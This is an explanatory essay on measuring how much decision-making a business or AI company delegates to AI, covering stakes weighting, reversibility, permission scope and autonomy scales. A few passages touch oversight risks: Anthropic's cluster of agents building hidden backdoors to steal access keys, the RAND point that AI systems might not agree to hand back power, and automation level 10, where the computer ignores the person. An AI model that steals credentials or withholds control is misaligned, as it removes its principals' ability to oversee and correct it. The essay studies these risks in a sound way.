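In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, the philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse. Two things are *incommensurable* if no unit can measure the value of both, and *incomparable* if neither is better, they aren't equal, and no other relation ranks them. Appointing a shop manager and pricing a bar of soap may be incommensurable, but they are comparable, because the appointment clearly matters more to the shop's future.

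In an example from *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, achieving a lifetime goal contributes far more to a good life than eating a gourmet meal, but it is hard to believe that it contributes 6.4 times as much. Calculating the stakes-weighted share requires numerical multiples like this, which the owner may not be able to give.

Chang also insists that things can be compared only in some stated respect. A hire may matter more to the staff than the Christmas prices do, but less to December's revenue, so the owner can't say which decision matters more without specifying what it should matter to. If two shops leave this unstated, they could publish similar shares that measure different things.

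Weighting is harder when neither decision seems to matter more. Suppose the owner compares hiring an assistant for a year with setting the Christmas prices and can't say that either is weightier. She then lengthens the assistant's contract by a week. If the two decisions had been exactly equal, the hire should now be weightier. She may well still think that neither is, which suggests that they were never equal. In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) uses this kind of reasoning to argue for a fourth relation beyond better, worse and equal, which she calls being *on a par*. Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo, whom she considers on a par in creativity.

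Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that one of Chang's main arguments for parity depends on the vagueness of "is comparable with". John Broome has argued that supposed cases of incomparability are really cases of vagueness. Chang replies that a principle Broome relies on is plausible only if a common unit exists. The shop owner doesn't need to settle the dispute. Whether her two decisions are on a par or the word "weightier" is vague, her judgement is not precise enough to give each an exact weight.

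She can use a range of weights instead. Suppose she is confident that hiring an assistant matters between 50 and 500 times as much as one price change. In a year when the AI makes 200 price changes and she makes one hire, its share is between 200 / 700 = 29% and 200 / 250 = 80%. That range is too wide to be a useful estimate of the AI's share in a single year, but it may still reveal a trend. If the AI makes 400 price changes the next year and she again makes one hire, the range is 44% to 89%. Although the two ranges overlap, the AI's share has risen at every weight she considers reasonable.

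Money can serve as a common unit by convention. Chang traces this idea to Aristotle, who thought beds and shoes had no common measure of value but that people needed money to trade them. The owner could ask how much she would pay to keep each decision in her own hands. By Chang's reasoning, her answers would measure her willingness to pay, not how much the decisions matter. But Chang allows exact numbers as an idealisation of an imprecise reality, and if the owner uses the same numbers every year, they should be good enough for rough comparisons.

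### Scores that only give an order

A popular alternative to dollar amounts is to sort decisions into low, medium and high stakes and score them 1, 2 and 3. The scores rank the decisions but don't measure how much more is at stake in one level than in another. Adding them up can therefore give an answer that depends on which numbers were chosen for the levels.

Suppose the AI makes three medium decisions in January. In February it makes one high decision and two low ones. Scoring the levels 1, 2 and 5 keeps them in the same order but reverses the two months:

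| | January: three medium | February: one high, two low |
|---|---|---|
| Low = 1, medium = 2, high = 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Low = 1, medium = 2, high = 5 | 6 | 7 |

Averaging has the same problem, since both months have three decisions. It would be safer to report that the AI made no high-stakes decisions in January and one in February, which is true under any labels.

Correct gaps between scores aren't enough to calculate a meaningful share, because the share also depends on where zero is. Temperature in Celsius has meaningful gaps but an arbitrary zero, so 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. Suppose the AI makes three low-stakes decisions and the owner makes one high-stakes decision. If low, medium and high stakes score 1, 2 and 3, the AI's share is 3 / 6 = 50%. If they score 0, 1 and 2, which have the same gaps, its share is 0 / 2 = 0%. A stakes-weighted share makes sense only if a weight of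 zero means that nothing depends on the decision and doubling the weight means that twice as much depends on it.

### Comparing grants without any weights

Some comparisons don't depend on the exact weights. If one grant of authority contains every decision in another and at least one more, it is larger. In the shop, the AI could issue refunds in January, and by April it could also reorder stock. The April grant is larger as long as the owner agrees that each decision has some positive weight.

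Klemisch-Ahlert proves that this rule, *ranking by inclusion*, ranks one grant above another exactly when all positive weightings do. If neither grant contains the other, some weights make the first larger and other weights make the second larger. No method can therefore rank more pairs without some information about the weights.

However, inclusion leaves many pairs of grants unranked. With four permissions (refunds, stock, pricing and shortlisting), an owner could make 15 different grants of at least one permission, which form 105 pairs. Inclusion leaves 55 of these pairs, or 52%, unranked. The share rises to 89% with ten permissions and to over 99% with twenty.

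Real grants aren't random combinations of permissions, so the proportion of pairs that can be ranked depends on which grants are compared. A principal who only ever adds permissions can rank her grants from any two dates. If she withdraws the refunds and adds the shop's advertising, she can't rank the new grant against the old one, because neither contains the other. Grants from two unrelated businesses can rarely be ranked, since each business has probably delegated something that the other has kept.

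However, most pairs of grants can be ranked if the owner puts the four permissions in order of importance, even without saying how much more important each one is. If weights add up, grant A is larger than grant B whenever each permission in B has its own counterpart in A that is at least as important. This leaves only 10 of the 105 pairs unranked. Most of those compare one important permission with several less important ones, such as shortlisting with refunds and stock together.

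Comparing grants by inclusion also works when the weights of separate decisions don't simply add up. Control over both a shop's prices and its stock may amount to more than the sum of the two, because together they largely determine what kind of shop it is. Adding separate weights would miss this, but by inclusion a grant covering prices and stock is still larger than one covering prices alone. Inclusion doesn't show how much larger, so adding the choice of paper bags and adding the power to borrow money both count only as an increase.

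### Letting a model score the stakes

In its February 2026 study of tool calls, Anthropic had Claude score the risk of each call. A score of 1 meant that nothing would follow if the action went wrong, and a score of 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. Claude also scored how independently the agent was acting. Anthropic then grouped similar actions into clusters and averaged the scores in each. These are some of the clusters it published as examples of high risk or high autonomy:

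| Cluster of actions | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building hidden backdoors to steal software access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving metallic sodium and reactive chemicals in laboratories | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Responding to fire emergencies and giving fire safety information | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
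| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

The vast majority of actions scored low on risk, and few clusters combined high risk with high autonomy. These scores give a useful rough picture, because counting tool calls can't distinguish an action involving a meeting reminder from one involving a container of sodium, and a model can score far more actions than any team of people could.

The scores are less suitable as weights. Anthropic relied on Claude's general judgement without defining criteria for each level, and it describes the scores as better for comparing actions than for interpreting any one score. An average of such scores can depend on how the levels are labelled, as in the January and February example. The scale also doesn't specify which kind of risk it compares. Retrieving medical records was rated riskier than responding to fires, which may be right for risks to privacy but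 seems odd for risks to life.

A ten-point scale would also compress large differences. One of the manufacturer's $20,000 contracts costs as much as 400 of its $50 purchases, but could count for at most ten of them. If Claude rated each purchase 1 and each contract 10, the AI's stakes-weighted share would be 990 / 1,090 = 91%, compared with 20% when weighted by money.

Anthropic's figures also have gaps where the stakes are highest. Anthropic excluded clusters with too few tool calls or customers, so the results could omit a rare decision with enormous stakes, which might make up most of a weighted sum. It couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades took place, and it believes many of the riskiest actions were security tests. Stealing access keys in a test puts almost nothing at stake but still raises the average.

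### Asking people about the biggest decisions

One way to avoid scoring every decision is to measure only the high-stakes ones. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests 14 metrics for tracking how far AI companies have automated their own research. Metric 7 is a survey about high-stakes decisions only, such as launching a large training run, dividing computing power between teams and deploying a model. In effect, this gives those decisions a weight of one and all others a weight of zero.

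For each decision or type of decision, researchers would tick whichever of these applied:

- the AI generated the initial options from which people chose;
- the AI provided analysis that informed the decision;
- the AI drafted memos or other documents for it;
- people adopted the AI's recommendations without significant modification;
- the AI raised a risk or concern that changed the decision.

Chan and colleagues suggest building a survey into the approval process, so that staff would answer it when they sign off a training run, for instance. Staff would rate how crucial the AI's involvement was overall and describe how people oversaw it.

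If a company makes 20 such decisions in a year and adopts the AI's recommendation without significant modification in eight, the share is 40%. Adding up the ticks would be a mistake, because drafting a memo and generating all the options don't give the AI equal influence.

The company still has to decide which decisions count as high-stakes, which is partly why Chan and colleagues rate the metric's feasibility as only low to moderate. Giving all other decisions zero weight can also hide much of the AI's influence. An AI might choose thousands of small experiments whose results leave only one sensible training run to launch, but the survey would cover only the launch.

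The answers may not be candid either. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers could have reputational reasons to understate the AI's involvement, since few people want to report that they simply approved what a machine suggested. If staff at this company admitted to only half of the eight cases, the reported share would be 20%. If relying on AI later became respectable and they reported every case, the reported share would double with no change in who decides. Comparing the answers with saved copies of the AI's recommendations would catch some of this underreporting.

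Companies may also be reluctant to publish the results, which could reveal their strategy and how they make decisions. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with totals for the whole industry. Industry totals would protect the companies but wouldn't show how much any one company had delegated.

In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that Anthropic's internal survey about its models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size, the framing and how finely the questions distinguished between cases. A survey like Metric 7 could use better questions, but its sample would still be small because even a large company makes few decisions of this kind. If a company makes 20 a year, one changed answer moves the share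 by five percentage points.

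## How much of what the AI decides can be undone?

Weighting by stakes leaves out whether the principal can correct a mistake. If the shop's AI underprices a bar of soap, the owner can correct the price within a minute, but she can't unsend an email. The *reversibility* of a decision is the cost and time it takes to restore the earlier position, along with any deadline after which that becomes impossible. For instance, a supplier might refund a mistaken payment for a small fee within 60 days and refuse after that.

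A weight, *r*, can express how hard a decision is to undo. Take what it would cost to undo a bad decision, including any damage that remains afterwards, and divide it by what the bad decision would cost if nobody corrected it. The result is 0 if undoing it is free, and it is set at 1 if undoing it is impossible or costs more than it saves. The *reversibility-weighted share* is then

(sum of *r* over the AI's decisions) / (sum of *r* over all decisions).

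Suppose the small manufacturer's AI sends 100 emails to customers in a month, and the director makes 20 payments of $20,000 each. A badly worded email costs $20 in goodwill, and an apology recovers only $4 of it, so *r* is 16 / 20 = 0.8. A payment to the wrong supplier costs $20,000 if nobody notices, but the director can recover it for $200, so *r* is 200 / 20,000 = 0.01.

| Weight | AI's emails | Director's payments | AI's share |
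|---|---|---|---|
| One per decision | 100 | 20 | 83% |
| Cost of an uncorrected mistake | $2,000 | $400,000 | 0.5% |
| Reversibility (*r*) | 80 | 0.2 | 99.8% |
| Cost multiplied by *r* | $1,600 | $4,000 | 29% |

The large payments can be refunded but the small emails can't be unsent, so weighting decisions by stakes ranks them in almost the opposite order from weighting them by irreversibility. Irreversibility alone gives a poorly worded thank-you email more weight than a refundable payment of any size. Multiplying the two weights gives the loss that would remain after the best available correction, which is usually a more useful measure.

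The director can also lower *r* without taking any decisions back from the AI. If she delays every email by an hour so that staff can cancel it, *r* falls even though the AI still writes the same emails. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) argues that only different tools or workflows, not a better AI model, can make an action easier to undo once the AI has taken it. The reversibility-weighted share is therefore a better measure of a principal's exposure to the AI's decisions than of how much the AI decides.

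### Deadlines and other people

When a decision can be undone only before a deadline, somebody has to notice the mistake in time. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve classes of action partly by how hard they are to undo. It rates a trade within a cancel window as partially reversible and the release of a wire transfer as irreversible. But if the AI trades at 2 a.m., the cancel window closes at 6 and the trader starts work at 8, the trade is irreversible in practice too.

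The same scheme rates a recommendation as fully reversible, which is true only until somebody acts on it. The shop owner can reconsider a rejected applicant that afternoon, but not after the applicant has taken another job.

*POLAR* (2026), a method for stopping risky tool calls before they run, gives each action a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for actions that are easier to undo. An action with an exact inverse keeps its full starting score. If somebody can only compensate for the action, the score is reduced by an amount that depends on the kind of loss. An action that can be undone only for a limited time keeps its score until the deadline, then drops to zero. One minus the score could serve as *r*.

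*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring exactly the position that existed before a decision. Somebody must have a full record of that position, the principal must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. An email to a customer fails the last condition once the customer reads it.

The record is often missing too. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Ways to undo effects in the outside world, such as payments, were even rarer.

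Undoing a decision can also do damage. Waghmare and Sufi tested ways to undo an AI agent's change to a file after a colleague had edited the same file. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all eight cases. Merging the versions preserved that work in the four cases where the two edits were in separate paragraphs. In the other four, the edits overlapped and the software left the file for a person to sort out. A decision can therefore become harder to undo as other people build on it, even if there is no formal deadline for undoing it.

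### The value of waiting

Economists also give irreversible decisions extra weight because these decisions remove the chance to learn more before committing. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, developed the idea for cases such as building on wild land. The OECD defines *quasi-option value* as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. This value arises only when the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible and there is an opportunity to learn more.

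Suppose the shop's AI can sign a two-year contract with a new supplier. The contract saves the shop $1,000 in the first year. In the second year, the shop gains $10,000 if the supplier's products are popular and loses $8,000 if they aren't. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the owner will know by the end of the first year whether the products are popular, even if she doesn't stock them.

- Signing now is worth $1,000 + ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $8,000 = $2,000 on average.
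- Waiting a year gives up the $1,000, but the owner then signs for the second year only if the products are popular, which is worth ½ × $10,000 = $5,000.

An AI that checked only whether the expected gain was positive would sign, although waiting is worth $3,000 more. If no news were coming, a contract for the second year alone would be worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $8,000 = $1,000. The news raises the value of waiting from $1,000 to $5,000, so the quasi-option value is $4,000. If the AI has already signed, the owner can't act on the same news, so the AI has in effect made next year's decision as well as this year's.

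Now suppose the owner may cancel after the first year for a fee, *c*. She would pay it only if the products turned out to be unpopular, so signing now is worth $6,000 − *c*/2. If cancelling is free, signing now is worth more than waiting. At a fee of $2,000 they are worth the same, and at $8,000 or more she would have no reason to cancel. The weight *r* is *c* / $8,000, which is 0.25 at the break-even fee. A yes-or-no label would put contracts with fees of $1,000 and $7,000 in the same category, because both can be cancelled.

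The argument for waiting has limits. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whatever the decision-maker did. If the owner can find out whether the products sell only by stocking them, she learns nothing by waiting, and signing now ($2,000) is better than waiting ($1,000). *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for caution holds more widely than economists had recognised, but can fail when people are very unwilling to trade income in one period for income in another. For example, a shop that needs the first year's $1,000 to pay its rent may be right to sign.

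### How many actions are irreversible?

In its February 2026 study of tool calls, Anthropic reported that only 0.8% of the sampled actions (about 8,000 calls) appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Claude classified each call from its context, such as the agent's instructions and the conversation so far, and could answer "not inferable". Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where possible, but privacy constraints prevented its researchers from inspecting customers' data themselves. The post itself gives no error rate for irreversibility and leaves the precise definitions and validation details to a PDF appendix.

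When the measured share is this low, small labeling errors can make it quite inaccurate. If Claude caught every irreversible call but wrongly flagged one in 200 reversible ones, the true share of irreversible calls would be about 0.3%. If it flagged no reversible calls but missed half of the irreversible ones, the true share would be 1.6%.

The 0.8% figure also depends on how irreversibility is defined. Waghmare and Sufi agree with Anthropic that an email to an outsider is irreversible, but Zhai and colleagues class it as compensable, because the sender can send a correction. If such emails make up much of the 0.8%, the figure would be much lower under Zhai and colleagues' definition.

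However, the 0.8% is a share of all calls, including those that change nothing, such as opening a file. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 62% of the 536 software tools in their registry as having no effect. If 62% of Anthropic's calls also had no effect, irreversible actions would make up about 2% of the rest (0.8 / 38).

Looking at calls one at a time can also hide irreversible results. Ten edits that are each easy to reverse may together leave a database that nobody can restore to its earlier state.

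Counting irreversible tools gives a much higher figure than counting irreversible calls. Zhai and colleagues define a *reversibility ratio*, the share of an agent's available tools whose actions either change nothing or can be exactly reversed. They infer that an agent with a ratio of 0.7 will take at least 30 hard-to-undo actions in every 100. That follows only if the agent uses its hard-to-undo tools at least as often as the others, on average. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 21.5% of their tools irreversible, while Anthropic's figure for calls was 0.8%. The two samples cover different tools, but such a wide gap suggests that agents use irreversible tools relatively rarely.

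The 21.5% is a rough figure because the labels are drafts. Sufi reviewed a sample of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. These ratings matched the draft labels for only 75 of 148 tools, and 67 of the other 73 tools were rated in a harder-to-undo class.

### A small share of a large number

At 1,000 actions a day, 0.8% means 8 irreversible actions a day, or about 2,900 a year. Anthropic's average draws heavily on software engineering, so it may fit a particular business badly. If one in ten of a customer-service agent's actions is an email to a customer, which can't be unsent, then 1,000 actions a day include 100 irreversible ones, or 36,500 a year.

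*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) argues that the risk of an irreversible loss rises with the number of AI actions, even when each action carries little risk. If each of *N* irreversible actions has the same independent chance *p* of being a serious mistake, the chance of at least one serious mistake is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each of 2,920 actions has a one-in-1,000 chance of being a mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is about 95%. If each has a one-in-10,000 chance, it is about 25%. In practice the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because the same model writes every email. One misunderstanding about the returns policy could produce 300 wrong emails before anybody notices, followed by months with none.

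The irreversible share can also fall while the total number of irreversible actions rises. If the business grows to 10,000 actions a day and halves the share to 0.4%, it will take 14,600 irreversible actions a year, five times as many as before. A principal should therefore record the total as well as the share.

### Taking back the authority

Reversing a decision is different from taking back the power to make it. Suppose the shop owner can reverse each of the AI's price changes for free. Every change has an *r* of 0, so pricing adds nothing to the AI's reversibility-weighted share, however long the arrangement lasts. Meanwhile, the assistant who used to set the prices leaves, nobody updates the old price file, and the owner forgets why the shop sells milk at a loss. After three years she can still correct any single price in a minute, but she might need months to learn to set prices without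 the AI.

In the RAND interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons why a society that had lost control to AI might not regain it. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many decision-making structures would be costly and complex. The shop owner can switch her AI off whenever she likes, so only the last two apply to her.

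*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates how much influence people have now from the probability that they lose it permanently. The same distinction is useful for a single principal. A company whose AI makes 90% of the decisions might have staff who could resume making them next week, while a company whose AI makes 30% might have no staff who still know how to make those decisions.

The difficulty of taking authority back may not rise steadily. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a community whose shared knowledge depends on its members continuing to learn. Accurate advice from AI gives them less reason to do so, which can create a tipping point, according to a summary by the MIT Stone Center. The study is a theoretical working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and it concerns whole communities, so it shows only that a sudden collapse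 is possible. Still, a company that has found taking authority back only slightly harder each year could be wrong to expect that trend to continue.

Keeping people in practice preserves an option, much as postponing the supplier contract did. Say there is a 20% chance that the owner will need to take back stock ordering next year. Relearning it would cost $30,000 from scratch, but only $5,000 if an assistant had kept placing some of the orders by hand. The practice would save her $25,000 in that case, so it is worth up to 0.2 × $25,000 = $5,000 a year to her, even if the AI orders better than the assistant does.

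### Testing whether people could take over again

In April 2026, Moon and Boudreaux recommended that organisations benchmark their "reversibility capacity", or ability to restore human decision-making if the loss of human agency to AI accelerated. They say this would require maintaining human expertise, institutional knowledge and "deliberative infrastructure". In June, RAND said it was developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models might affect human decision-making.

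A benchmark could test each of Moon and Boudreaux's requirements separately. To test expertise, staff could decide a set of past cases without seeing the AI's answers, and the organisation could compare their speed and accuracy with results from before the handover. To test institutional knowledge, someone who wasn't involved could try to work out from the records what the AI decided in a sample of recent cases, and why. Deliberative infrastructure presumably means the meetings, committees and approval procedures through which people make decisions together. The organisation could check that these still exist and that the people involved have time for them.

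The principal could also switch the AI off for a week and measure how much of its work staff can do. Suppose a wholesaler's AI handles 200 orders a day. With the AI off, staff handle 60 orders (30%) on Monday and 110 (55%) by Friday. If the same test two years later gives a Friday figure of only 20%, the handover has become much harder to reverse, even though the AI handled every order in normal weeks throughout.

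An announced drill would probably overestimate this capacity, because staff can prepare for it and postpone difficult cases until the AI is back. People also cannot resume making decisions that no person ever made. The second-hand bookseller could never make his AI's 49,500 price adjustments by hand, so the sensible test is whether his business could survive without them.

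## How much is the AI permitted to decide, whether or not it does?

In February, the shop owner raised the AI's limit on stock orders from $2,000 to $10,000. Its orders stayed small, so counting its decisions would not have revealed the change. Suppose a software update in November makes the AI favour bulk discounts, and it starts placing orders of $9,500. A measure based on use would show a large delegation in November, even though the owner delegated the authority in February and did nothing in November.

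*Permission scope* is the range of actions the AI may take, whether or not it takes them. Measuring it shows what could happen under the present arrangements. Unused authority can also affect how other people behave. For example, a supplier who knows the AI can approve a $10,000 order has a reason to propose one.

However, scope is a poor guide to what the AI does. An AI that may move prices by 15% but always charges the list price has a wide scope but no effect on what customers pay.

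### What a permission consists of

A permission has at least five parts. These are the shop's at the end of February:

| Class of action | Limit | What the AI can reach | Ends | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | $50 each | Customers' emails, sales records | No end date | None |
| Stock orders | $10,000 each | Suppliers' ordering systems | No end date | None |
| Price changes | Within 15% of list price | The shop's price file | No end date | None |
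| Shortlisting | Five people per vacancy | Job applications | With each vacancy | Owner makes the hire |

The limit on each stock order doesn't cap total spending. If the AI can place one order a day, it can spend up to $300,000 in a 30-day month. A monthly cap of $15,000 would cut that maximum by 95% without changing the limit on each order.

Whether an AI needs approval for an action is separate from what the action can affect. According to *Permission modes*, a page of Anthropic's Claude Code manual, the modes determine whether Claude asks before it acts, while a sandbox (a restricted area in which programs run) and other barriers determine what the action can affect. The same command to delete every file, run without approval, is harmless in a disposable copy of a project but disastrous on a company's live server.

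Users can also write rules that allow particular tools, block them or make Claude ask first. Blocking rules apply in every mode, including the one that bypasses permission checks, so an accurate record of scope needs to include what the principal has forbidden.

Duration is easy to overlook because a week-long permission and one with no end date look the same on the day the owner grants them. When a permission expires, her cumulative delegation falls, even if she has forgotten about the permission.

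### Scores from statutes and factories

Political scientists faced a similar problem when they tried to measure how much authority the US Congress gives to government agencies. In *Delegating Powers* (1999), David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran scored major laws passed after the Second World War. For each law, they calculated a *delegation ratio*, the share of its major provisions that delegate authority to the executive. They also calculated a *constraint ratio*, the share of 14 types of constraint that the law contains, such as spending limits, time limits and reporting requirements. Their discretion index is

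delegation ratio × (1 − constraint ratio).

If a law delegates authority in 40 of its 50 provisions and contains seven of the 14 types of constraint, the index is 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. Subtracting the constraint ratio from the delegation ratio would give 0.3, and could produce negative scores. A law with the same constraints that delegated authority in only ten of its 50 provisions would score −0.3 by subtraction, but 0.1 on the index.

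Epstein and O'Halloran found that Congress gave the executive less discretion when the president belonged to the other party. This is some evidence that the index measures something real, because legislators have more reason to withhold authority from an opponent.

The shop owner could use the same formula. Suppose she lists 20 classes of decision and eight types of constraint. In the first year, she permits the AI to make eight classes of decision and applies two constraints, so the index is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. In the second year, she permits 12 classes and applies four constraints. The index is again 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, although the AI's permissions now cover 50% more classes.

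She has delegated no more authority than before only if the two new constraints are strict enough. A monthly spending cap could restrict the AI a great deal, while a monthly report she never opens doesn't restrict it at all, but the formula counts each as one constraint. She should therefore publish both ratios along with the index. The formula also applies the constraint ratio to everything she has delegated, so a spending cap lowers the score for shortlisting candidates as much as the score for ordering stock.

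Economists have measured delegation inside companies by asking managers what they are allowed to decide. In *The Organization of Firms Across Countries* (2012), Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen studied almost 4,000 firms. They asked how much a plant manager could invest without approval from headquarters. They also scored the manager's control over hiring, new products, and sales and marketing, each from 1 (headquarters decides everything) to 5 (the manager has complete power).

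Dollars and five-point scores can't simply be added together, so Bloom and colleagues converted each answer to a *z-score*:

*z* = (answer − average answer) / standard deviation,

where the standard deviation measures how widely the answers vary. They then averaged the four z-scores. Here is how this works for one manager, with made-up figures:

| | Manager's answer | Average | Standard deviation | *z* |
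|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment limit | $50,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | +1 |
| Hiring | 4 | 3 | 1 | +1 |
| New products | 2 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Sales and marketing | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The manager's score is 1 / 4 = 0.25, so he has slightly more authority than average. Bloom and colleagues found that firms headquartered in regions with higher trust gave their plant managers more authority.

The method works well for comparing firms at one time, but it can hide a general increase in delegation. Suppose every firm doubles its managers' investment limits. This manager may now invest $100,000, but the average has risen to $60,000 and the standard deviation to $40,000, so his *z* is still +1. Similarly, if every firm gave its AI agents more authority each year, scores based on each year's own average and standard deviation could stay flat. Using the first year's average and standard deviation for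 every year solves this. The manager's *z* for investment would then rise to 3.5, and his overall score to about 0.88.

### Permission lists at AI companies

Chan and colleagues propose a direct record of scope as Metric 14 of their set for AI companies. It lists the actions that AI systems may take and the level of human review or approval each one needs. Their examples include modifying production code (the code that runs a live product), starting training runs, deploying models and accessing sensitive data. For each action, the company would report the default level of permission and any notable exceptions.

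They rate the metric's feasibility as moderate to high, because a company that uses AI agents for research must already decide what the agents may do. The metric only requires the company to write those decisions down systematically. By contrast, their survey on high-stakes decisions requires someone to judge how much the AI contributed to each decision.

Totals from such a list can be misleading. Suppose a company tracks 40 actions:

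| | Forbidden | Needs approval | Needs no approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| July | 14 | 12 | 14 |

The number of actions that need approval hasn't changed. The company may have moved six actions from forbidden to needing approval, and six others from needing approval to not needing it. Or it may have moved six actions straight from forbidden to not needing approval. The company therefore needs to report how each action's level changed. If some actions moved to a looser level and none to a stricter one, the scope has grown, whatever the actions' weights.

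Chan and colleagues point out that written permissions may differ from practice. Staff may grant exceptions readily or approve requests without much thought. Descriptions of the actions also need to be specific enough to be informative but general enough to compare between companies. "Modify production code", for example, could cover both correcting a spelling mistake and rewriting the payment system.

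Detailed lists could also reveal security weaknesses, so companies may prefer to publish summaries, such as whether AI systems can modify production code on their own. But a yes-or-no summary wouldn't change if the company extended that permission from one minor program to every program it runs.

### Scales of automation

Engineers have long ranked machines by how much they leave to people. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these rankings to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. In the version commonly used today, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3, and one at level 4. At level 5 it acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time. From level 7 it acts by itself. It always informs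 the person at level 7, does so only on request at level 8, and does so only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

Parasuraman and colleagues later applied levels separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The shop's AI analyses job applications with almost no supervision, but in choosing an employee it only narrows the options, which is about level 3. A single level for "hiring" would hide this difference.

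For AI agents, Feng and colleagues describe the user's role instead, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025):

- L1, operator: the user directs every action and the agent acts on command.
- L2, collaborator: the user and the agent plan and work together, and the user can take over at any point.
- L3, consultant: the agent leads, but asks for the user's expertise and preferences.
- L4, approver: the agent involves the user only when it fails, reaches a risky point or needs approval.
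- L5, observer: the user can read the agent's activity logs and switch it off, but has no other way to get involved.

These roles are easy to recognise, and L4 is close to how many businesses use agents now. But they only describe how the user and the agent share control, which is one part of permission scope. Feng and colleagues give Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, as an example of L5, and the coding agent Devin as one of L4. Devin could still have far more authority than Voyager if a company lets it change software that customers depend on.

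Different scales can also use the same word in opposite ways. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares Feng and colleagues' scale, which describes the user's role, with an earlier one by Morris and colleagues, which describes the AI's role. At level 2 of the earlier scale, the AI is a consultant and acts only when a person calls on it. At level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant, while the agent plans and carries out the work. A company that reports "consultant-level" AI without naming the scale could mean either.

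Converting one scale to another also loses detail. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five levels, AL0 to AL4, and matches each to a range on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Somebody who knows only that a system is at one of those five levels can't recover its exact place among the original ten. (Anthropic's scale from AL0 to AL5 uses similar labels but is a different scale.)

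### Reading permissions from source code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, tried scoring agents without running them or interviewing their owners. They read the source code of ten applications built with AutoGen, a free framework for building AI agents. Three researchers scored each application as lower, middle or higher in autonomy on five attributes:

- actions, from conversation only, through a preset list of tools, to running any code;
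- environment, from tight limits on internet access, memory and computing power to access to both the internet and the machine on which the agent runs;
- orchestration, from a fixed sequence of steps to interactions with no set end;
- human in the loop, from always consulting the user to never doing so;
- observability, from dashboards that explain what the agent is doing to no logs at all.

Some of these scores come from a single setting, such as AutoGen's setting for human input, which can be "always", "terminate" or "never". The table gives the number of applications at each level and the researchers' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

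| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.47 |

The low kappa for actions matters because the actions an agent may take are the core of permission scope, but it is partly a statistical effect. When eight of ten applications belong in one category, researchers will often agree by chance, and kappa is adjusted to discount chance agreement. If the individual scores were spread like the final ones, a kappa of 0.30 for actions would mean that two researchers agreed about 78% of the time, and the kappa of 0.67 for orchestration would mean that they agreed about 80% of the time.

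Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that the AutoGen settings may not show every action an agent can take, because developers can write their own tools or bring in other frameworks. Approval settings can also be misleading, because an application may have one sub-agent that talks to the user while several others work without consulting anyone.

Cihon and colleagues say that the method could eventually cover all open-source AutoGen applications, with AI doing the grading. That would make it one of the few measures of scope that outsiders could apply in the same way to thousands of systems. But source code usually doesn't show which accounts an agent will use when it runs. An agent allowed to run any code on an office computer gets the same score whether that computer stores the password to a test account or to the company's bank account.

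### What users of a coding agent have granted

The best evidence on the permissions that people actually give AI comes from Claude Code. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking for approval of each action, in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. (Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often.)

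Anthropic says the gradual rise suggests that trust built up steadily. It also points out that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so some users may have wanted auto-approve from the start but taken a while to change the settings.

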